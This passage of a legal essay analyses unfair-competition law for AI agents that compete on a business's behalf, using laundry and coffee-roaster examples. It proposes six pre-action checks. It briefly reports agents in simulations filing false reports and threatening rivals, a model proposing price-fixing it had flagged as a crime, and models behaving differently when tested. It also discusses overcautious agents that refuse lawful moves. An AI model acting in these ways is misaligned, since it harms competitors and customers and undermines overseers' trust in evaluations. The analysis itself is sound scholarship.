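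Suppose a lawyer would charge $2,000 to prove one falsehood and the loss it caused. No single falsehood is worth suing over. B could bring all its claims in one lawsuit, but that might cost $60,000 plus $25 for each falsehood, which is still more than B could recover. If B has an agent that collects the emails and matches them to missing orders, the cost might fall to $20,000 plus $5 for each falsehood.

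| How B sues | Cost | Damages | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 separate lawsuits | $3,000,000 | $45,000 | −$2,955,000 |
| One lawsuit, prepared by lawyers | $97,500 | $45,000 | −$52,500 |
| One lawsuit, B's agent finds every falsehood | $27,500 | $45,000 | +$17,500 |
| One lawsuit, B's agent finds 450 falsehoods | $22,250 | $13,500 | −$8,750 |

With its own agent, B needs to find 800 of the falsehoods to break even. That will be difficult, because A sent them privately to the restaurants, many of which have no reason to forward them. Even if B finds that many, the lawsuit may not deter A. If A gained $30 each time B lost $30, it would pay B $24,000 for the 800 falsehoods and keep $21,000 from the rest.

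The law has some answers to this. Under the Second Restatement, a plaintiff suing for injurious falsehood may prove a general loss of business if it is impossible to identify the customers who left. But this rule helps more with public posts than with emails to 40 known restaurants. Courts can award punitive damages for deliberate lies, and under the Lanham Act they can order a false advertiser to give up its profits. But the Act covers only commercial advertising or promotion, and A could argue that 1,500 different private messages do not amount to a campaign.

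Human salesmen could also tell 1,500 small lies in a year, but A would have to pay them, and some would refuse, or resign and tell B what they had been doing. Using an agent removes most of those obstacles, so more of the deterrence has to come from the law.

### What existing law does about scale

Defenders of the current test can reply that it was never meant to be the only limit on competitors. Antitrust law deals with firms that become too powerful, courts can order a firm to stop, and legislatures can write rules for particular kinds of automation. Rivals will also have agents of their own.

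Antitrust law responds mainly to a firm's market power, not the speed of its software. Even a small laundry can send 40 offers at dawn or 1,500 falsehoods in a year. The law does restrict exclusive contracts that shut competitors out of a large part of a market, but courts seldom condemn contracts that last only a year. Antitrust law may also miss power that comes from agents. *Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025) points out that an agent buying for many customers combines their bargaining power. An agent that represents a quarter of a retailer's customers could probably dictate terms to it, although that share is well below what usually counts as monopoly power. The agent might also combine small shares of several markets, such as flashlights and tomatoes, which antitrust courts normally examine separately. If most of the restaurants used the same purchasing agent, that agent's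 preference for A could ruin B even if none of them conspired.

Injunctions are useful against conduct that continues, but they can take months. Bidder's Edge announced in November 1999 that it had resumed listing eBay's auctions, and Judge Whyte issued the injunction in May 2000. That was soon enough for eBay, because the main danger was that other companies would later copy Bidder's Edge. It would be far too late for a laundry that lost every customer in one morning. Courts are also reluctant to ban statements before finding them false.

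Specific rules have a better record. American lawmakers have written at least three that address conduct automation makes cheap:

- A 2010 amendment to the Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing, which means placing an order in a futures market while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept. Fast traders cancel most of their orders for legitimate reasons, so Congress prohibited the intention and not the number of cancellations.
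- The BOTS Act of 2016 forbids people to get around the security measures that ticket sellers use to limit how many tickets each buyer can get. It does not ban ticket-buying software as such.
- A 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans fake reviews, including those written by AI, and companies that knowingly break it may have to pay more than $50,000 for each violation.

All three rules prohibit some form of deception or evasion, much as Bowen's list did, and none bans speed. They support the principle of judging conduct by its method. The penalty for fake reviews also applies even to small lies, because it does not depend on how much each one cost a competitor. But these rules came years after the practices became common, and each covers a narrow field. The rule on reviews would not apply to the emails A's agent sent to chefs, and B could not sue under that rule or the BOTS Act because government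 agencies enforce them.

Giving B an agent helps in some of these cases and makes others worse. B's agent could answer A's dawn offers within minutes, so the restaurants could compare both bids. When A and B are trying to persuade chefs, each chef could hear both sides at full speed, although Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the best models might then decide which positions those models will argue for. An agent would also help B find lies. But if B responds to A's price checks with price checks of its own, both booking sites slow down. If B answers 300 complaints with 300 more, the city's officials have 600 to read. And two laundries that can copy each other in a week have even less reason to develop anything than a single laundry that fears being copied.

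Easy enforcement also has a drawback. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that most legal enforcement is now partial because human time and attention are limited. He worries about governments using AI agents to punish every minor offense. Competitors could similarly use agents to pursue rivals over minor violations in states such as California, where breaking an ordinance may count as improper means.

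The reply therefore works for honest offers if customers can change their minds, and for price checks if courts consider the combined load. It is weakest for copying, where only a legislature could restore the lost head start. For mass lawsuits and small lies, judges could do more with existing law by treating the whole campaign as one act. Courts applying Kozinski's test already do this when they examine the policy behind a series of suits. A court could likewise examine whether A had its agent send out claims about B without regard for their truth. That would be recklessness, which is enough for injurious falsehood, and B could prove it from A's instructions and records without calling 40 chefs to testify. B would still need some evidence of how much business it lost because of the campaign.

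## Can the improper-means test be given to an AI agent as a rule of conduct?

The improper-means test was written for judges and needs some changes before an AI agent can use it as a rule of conduct. A judge applies the test after a business has lost customers, when both sides have lawyers and the customers can testify about why they left. An AI agent would have to apply it before sending an email, within seconds and with information from only one side.

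If A lies about B's detergent and no restaurant believes the lie, B has lost nothing and has no claim for interference. But an AI agent does not know in advance whether a lie will work, so its rule has to forbid lying even when nobody loses business. The rule needs no burden of proof, because the agent has nobody to convince. The agent has its own draft and the sources it used, so it can often check a claim more easily than a jury could years later. But it may not know that a customer has signed a contract with someone else, which would come out in a lawsuit.

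The seven factors in section 767 would be especially awkward as a rule of conduct. An agent that tried to weigh them for 400 emails a week might treat the same facts differently on different days, and its owner could not predict either answer.

Still, a rule that guides the agent in advance is useful where lawsuits work badly. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which describes a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge, notes that it may be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when an AI system uses criminal means to carry out an innocent command. The laundry owner who wrote "Win back our customers" is in a similar position. B would also prefer that the agent never make up chemical burns, even if B could bring a strong lawsuit over them.

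### Six checks before acting

The competitor's privilege can become a series of checks that an agent makes in order:

1. Identify whose business the move would affect and whether the principal competes for it. If the principal does not, the privilege offers no justification, so go to step 6.
2. Find out whether the customer has promised to stay with the rival. If so, do not urge the customer to leave before the promise ends. If the customer may leave after giving notice, make an offer that allows for the notice period.
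3. Compare the method with the list of improper means: fraud, false statements about a rival, threats, unfounded lawsuits or complaints, sabotage, hacking, bribery and theft of secrets. If it matches, stop. Make a factual claim about a rival only with a reliable source for it.
4. Check whether the move depends on an agreement with a competitor about prices, customers, territories or whom to deal with. If so, stop.
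5. Work out what the move would achieve apart from harming the rival. If the answer is nothing, stop. If the move would pay only because it prevents the rival from serving customers, go to step 6.
6. When an answer is unclear, describe the move and the doubt to the principal, and wait.

None of the steps depends on whether the rival will survive, so an agent that held back a good offer because it might bankrupt a competitor would be misapplying the privilege.

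The owner can answer a question at step 6 by supplying a missing fact or accepting a risk the law allows him to take, but he cannot approve a lie or a price agreement. The agent has to run the checks on its whole campaign as well as on each message, because 300 individually arguable complaints can be improper together.

Steps 4 and 5 are more cautious than the law in some respects. Competitors may lawfully agree on some things, such as sharing a delivery van, but an owner who wants such a deal should have a lawyer arrange it, not the agent. In Utah, a purely spiteful move may be lawful if the means are proper, but a business loses little by having an agent that won't make one.

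The procedure also helps with vague orders. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare interpreting such orders to implied authority, a human agent's power to do what he reasonably understands a task to require. Someone told to send a document by overnight mail, for example, may choose the courier. An AI agent told to win customers may likewise choose whom to write to and what to emphasize, but a principal cannot give it authority, implied or express, to break the law.

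### Eight moves for a coffee roaster

Pell Coffee has four employees and sells beans to 30 cafés. Its main competitor, Grange, is about three times as large. Pell's owner gives an AI agent access to the company's email and a purchasing budget, and tells it to "get us ten more cafés by the end of March." The agent comes up with eight possible moves.

| Move | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|
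| Offer beans at $9 a pound to cafés that pay Grange $10.50 and may leave at any time | None | Go ahead |
| Persuade a café that has promised to buy from Grange until November to switch now, and pay the damages it would owe | 2 | Offer to start in November |
| Tell cafés that Grange's beans are moldy, based on an anonymous online post | 3 | Stop |
| Propose to a third roaster that each stay out of the other's neighborhood | 4 | Stop |
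| Send a café's purchasing manager a $200 gift card | 3 | Offer the café a $200 discount |
| Undercut a Grange quote, marked "confidential," that a café owner has forwarded | 3 | Find out whether the café promised secrecy |
| Report Grange for selling coffee as organic without certification | 3 | Check first, then report only what the agent knows |
| Buy all 40 sacks of a Guatemalan coffee that Grange needs for its most popular blend | 5 | Ask Pell's owner |

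The first five are fairly easy. The story about mold might be true, but the agent has no good reason to believe it. Rewriting it as a question ("Have you heard about the mold at Grange?") would not help, because the question still implies that Grange has mold. The agent could look for an inspection report instead.

The forwarded quote is a harder case. Buyers often show one seller another's price to get a better one, and the word "confidential" at the bottom of a page does not prove that the café agreed to keep the quote secret. If the café did agree, Pell could be using a trade secret that it had reason to know came from a broken promise. The agent should therefore ask the café whether it agreed. Pell can still make an offer in the meantime. It can have the price set by a new session of the agent that has not been given the quote, an option it would not have with a human salesman who had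 read it.

The organic label is also harder to judge than it looks. In the United States, most businesses need certification to sell a product as organic, and the Department of Agriculture publishes a list of certified operations. Suppose Grange is not on it. An accurate report would protect cafés that pay extra for organic beans, and Pell may benefit from that. But the list may be out of date, or a certified company may be roasting the organic line for Grange. So the agent should tell the department that it could not find Grange on the list, not that Grange is cheating its customers. It should not write to the cafés yet, because many would read even that careful sentence as an accusation.

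A sound report can also become part of an improper campaign. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents made false reports to remove competitors, and a few also tried to get other agents to file reports or threatened competitors. Pell's agent should report Grange once, without recruiting others to report or offering to keep quiet if Grange raises its prices.

The Guatemalan coffee is the hardest case. Pell needs ten sacks. The other 30 would cost $18,000, and the agent expects to resell them later for $15,000. It also expects six cafés to leave Grange for Pell when they can't get their usual blend. Each café would bring Pell $150 a month in profit, so Pell would recover the $3,000 loss in less than four months.

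Buying coffee is not on the list of improper means, and Pell has a competitive purpose because it wants the cafés' business, so in most states Grange would probably have no claim. But the plan works only by making Grange's coffee unavailable. The cafés would get nothing better than before, and some would lose a blend they preferred. If Grange found the same beans elsewhere, Pell would just lose $3,000. Antitrust lawyers sometimes use a similar test, asking whether conduct would make economic sense if it did not weaken competition.

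The agent should describe all of this to Pell's owner, who may decide to go ahead. The purchase would pass step 5 if the agent expected the price of Guatemalan coffee to rise and could sell the extra sacks for $21,000, because Pell would then profit whatever happened to Grange.

### How this fits proposals for law-following agents

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals would benefit. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen," which obey the law only when breaking it would harm the principal too much. A henchman working for Pell would send the cafés the mold story unless they were likely to forward it to Grange.

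The idea has roots in ordinary agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes a human agent has his own duty to obey the law, so a principal cannot profit by having someone else do the harm. Riedl and Desai also conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to their principals except when an action would break the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, rather than asking agents to follow every law perfectly. Their case is strongest for agents that do government work, and they are unsure when private businesses should have to use law-following agents. Pell's agent therefore falls in the area they are unsure about, although they would presumably want any agent to avoid fraud and threats.

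An agent that obeyed the laws on fraud, bribery, hacking and price-fixing would already avoid most improper means, because most states define improper means by reference to other laws. The competitor's privilege adds the rule about binding contracts and, more importantly, permission to take a rival's customers. An agent trained to avoid harming people might hesitate to take all of Grange's customers with cheaper beans if it had only a list of crimes and torts to follow.

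Kolt wants more from an agent than correct behavior. He borrows an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that people in a well-functioning legal system take an "internal point of view." They use legal rules as standards for judging their own conduct, and don't merely calculate the penalty for breaking them. An agent with this point of view would refuse to spread the mold story even if nobody could trace it. But Kolt admits that researchers may not be able to build one.

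A simpler measure is to tell the agent explicitly to comply with the relevant law. According to Kolt, projects at his laboratory have found that this improves compliance in some cases. He also warns that models often recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently. If Pell's owner puts the six steps into the agent's instructions and it passes a trial with imaginary cafés, he therefore has only a little evidence of what it will do with real ones.

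### What developers have written down

Developers already give their models written rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but it thinks clear rules make the most sense when mistakes have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

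The last two fit competition well. Pell's owner wants more sales, and another roaster's agent may be trying to talk Pell's agent into a price agreement. In the vending-machine tests, one Claude model identified price-fixing as a possible crime and later made similar proposals anyway. This favors firm rules for steps 3 and 4 and leaves step 5 to judgment.

Anthropic ranks ethical behavior, including honesty, above helpfulness to the user, so an agent built on Claude should refuse to spread the mold story. But as Kolt points out, breaking the law is not among the document's "hard constraints," the few things Claude must never do.

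The constitution comes closest to the improper-means test in its discussion of people and groups that seek great power. Anthropic wants Claude to consider, among other things, whether they are gaining it through a process widely recognized as fair or through fraud, coercion and deception. Bowen drew much the same line for shipowners in 1889. However, Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether the power will remain accountable, and the competitor's privilege has no such condition. A roaster that honestly wins every café in the city keeps the privilege, even if the cafés then have no other supplier.

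The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, required models to comply with applicable laws, which would rule out most improper means. Riedl and Desai discuss an example from that version in which a company's assistant declines to give information about a competitor's product and offers to describe the company's own. Grange could not complain if Pell's agent did this, because a seller has no duty to advertise for its rivals. Riedl and Desai are concerned instead about an agent that is supposed to shop for the buyer but secretly favors certain sellers. A café's purchasing agent would betray the café by doing this.

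### Broader tests from other legal systems

A designer could replace the list of improper means with a more general standard. The best known is Article 10bis of the Paris Convention, an international treaty on industrial property, which defines unfair competition as any act of competition "contrary to honest practices in industrial or commercial matters." The article specifically prohibits causing confusion with a competitor, discrediting a competitor with false claims, and misleading the public about goods. National courts and legislatures have to decide what else is dishonest.

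AI models may be fairly good at predicting what people would consider honest. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe research comparing how language models and people judge whether someone behaved reasonably. Their judgments were often similar, but they shared a bias. When deciding whether someone was negligent for not taking a precaution, both models and people gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. An agent with the same bias might treat a practice as honest because everyone in the trade does it. For example, if most roasters' agents exaggerated how fresh their beans were, the agent could start to consider that honest.

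German law has a more specific test. Section 4 of the Act against Unfair Competition prohibits the targeted obstruction of competitors. German courts accept that all competition obstructs rivals to some extent, so obstruction alone is not enough. It may be unfair if its aim is to drive a competitor out rather than to advance one's own business, or if it leaves the competitor unable to bring products to market properly by their own efforts. Courts consider the interests of everyone involved.

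Buying up the Guatemalan coffee comes much closer to breaking this rule than to doing anything on the American list. The second part of step 5 is similar, but it sends the question to the owner instead of forbidding the purchase. That seems right for an agent, because a German judge can hear from importers about whether Grange could have found other beans, while the agent may only be able to guess.

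China has gone further in naming acts that software makes easy. Its revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 15, 2025, prohibits businesses from abusing platform rules to harm others with fake transactions, fake reviews or malicious returns. It also prohibits them from taking a competitor's data by getting around technical protections. An agent can apply such rules easily, without a theory of fairness. For example, it can tell that it should not order 60 bags of coffee from Grange in order to send them all back.

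But the same unfair-competition law can also restrict competition on price, because it prohibits platforms from forcing their merchants to sell below cost. That protects small sellers from a powerful company but may keep some prices higher for customers. A designer who copied every rule of this kind into Pell's agent could end up protecting Grange from cheaper coffee.

### Vague words and different laws

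Critics may say that "improper" is too vague for a machine to apply. One response, which O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, is to let the agent predict how a court would rule. They would not let it count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, because these affect who wins, not whether the act was legal. U.S. federal judges make a similar prediction when they have to guess how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law.

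Predicting how a court would rule is useful for the forwarded quote, where the agent might tell the owner that a court would probably side with Pell. It is dangerous for fraud, because an agent that sends any statement with a 70 percent chance of being lawful will send many lies. If a statement would mislead a café in the ordinary sense of the word, the agent should not send it, even if it can argue that a court would excuse it.

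The law also varies by state. If a café in Utah has promised to buy from Grange until November, Pell could probably win its business now with an honest offer, but the same offer to a café in California could make Pell liable. Pell could have its agent follow the stricter rule everywhere, which would cost it a few months' sales to the Utah café. For a small roaster, that is likely cheaper than legal advice. A national chain with 2,000 such customers would have good reason to pay a lawyer and give its agent different instructions for each state.

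Following the strictest rule on every subject would be a mistake, because some laws protect established firms at their customers' expense. An owner also cannot assume that an agent that does well on California law will do equally well on German law. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that many evaluations of legal AI depend on the jurisdiction they cover.

### An agent that asks too often

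Suppose Pell's agent drafts 400 messages a week and asks him about 5 percent of them. If each question takes three minutes, he spends an hour a week answering. If it asks about 30 percent, he spends six hours or, more likely, starts approving everything without reading it, so the questions slow the agent down without making it more careful.

Too much caution also hurts the cafés, because an agent that refuses to mention Grange will never tell them that its beans cost $1.50 a pound less. The habit might spread to other subjects. Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where it doesn't help people may learn that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about meeting their needs.

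The workshop participants also noted that an agent that obeyed every minor rule to the letter could make some laws harsher than legislators intended. Pell's agent does not need to ask a lawyer whether "Pell's best coffee yet" is a factual claim.

Owners can reduce the number of questions by answering them once for a whole category. Pell's owner might decide that the agent may always use a price that a café is free to share but must never contact a café about leaving a fixed-term contract early. Testers should count both the improper moves the agent makes and the proper moves it wrongly avoids, because an agent that never sent an email would get a perfect score if only improper moves were penalized.

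### Lawful moves that still seem unfair

The opposite worry is that an agent will obey the rule and still behave badly. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally." Schneier expected it to find loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) likewise warns of actions that become harmful only at superhuman speed or scale.

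One response is to have the agent follow the law's purpose as well as its wording. Since the competitor's privilege exists largely to let customers choose, the agent can ask whether a move gives the cafés a better choice, as the $9 offer does, or takes one away, as buying up Grange's beans does.

But it is less clear that an agent should refuse a lawful move on this ground. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that passes over the cheapest record player because another seller has promised to fight animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values the agent was trained on. Its user pays more to satisfy a preference he never expressed. If Pell's agent silently dropped the Guatemalan plan, it would make a similar choice for Pell's owner.

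The company that trained the agent would also be making that choice for thousands of businesses. O'Keefe and colleagues count legitimacy among the main advantages of law over a developer's moral principles, because elected legislatures make laws. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the related argument that Anthropic overstates the legitimacy of Claude's constitution. Sending lawful but doubtful moves to the owner avoids most of this problem. The owner is answerable for his business, and if he approves the plan, Grange will have a written record of who decided.

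Some owners will approve every profitable move that is lawful. If enough do and customers suffer, a legislature can ban the practice, as China's legislature has done with malicious returns.

### Competing against an agent with no rule

An honest agent may lose customers to a dishonest one. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that, from the owner's point of view, every built-in legal limit is "a tax on the principal's goals," and they expect some people to prefer henchmen.

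Suppose Pell's agent would win 10 cafés honestly and 14 by lying about Grange. At $150 a month each, the four extra cafés are worth $7,200 a year. If losing a lawsuit would cost Pell $60,000, lying is profitable on average for that year as long as the chance of losing a lawsuit is below 12 percent. A small competitor that never sees the emails may well have a lower chance than that of suing and winning.

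Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers charged more to cover businesses with dishonest agents. But O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that insurance does not seem to have led companies to improve their cybersecurity much, and insurers know even less about AI agents.

Other remedies would take away what the dishonest agent gains. A customer can already cancel a contract he signed because of the other side's fraud, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could also let people out of bad deals that a henchman led them into. A café that signed with Pell because of the mold story could then return to Grange, but only if it learned the truth.

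A legal duty on everyone who builds or uses commercial agents would go furthest, because Pell would no longer have to choose between honesty and keeping up with its competitors. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because people can run some models on their own computers without the developer's safeguards.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the government could use agents that refuse to deal with any agent not verified as law-following. Businesses might do the same. A café could reasonably tell its purchasing agent to ignore sellers whose agents aren't verified, and Pell could do the same with its own suppliers. But if Pell's agent and the other roasters' agents agreed not to deal with Grange's agent until it was verified, they could be organizing a group boycott, and under step 4 Pell's agent would have to stop.
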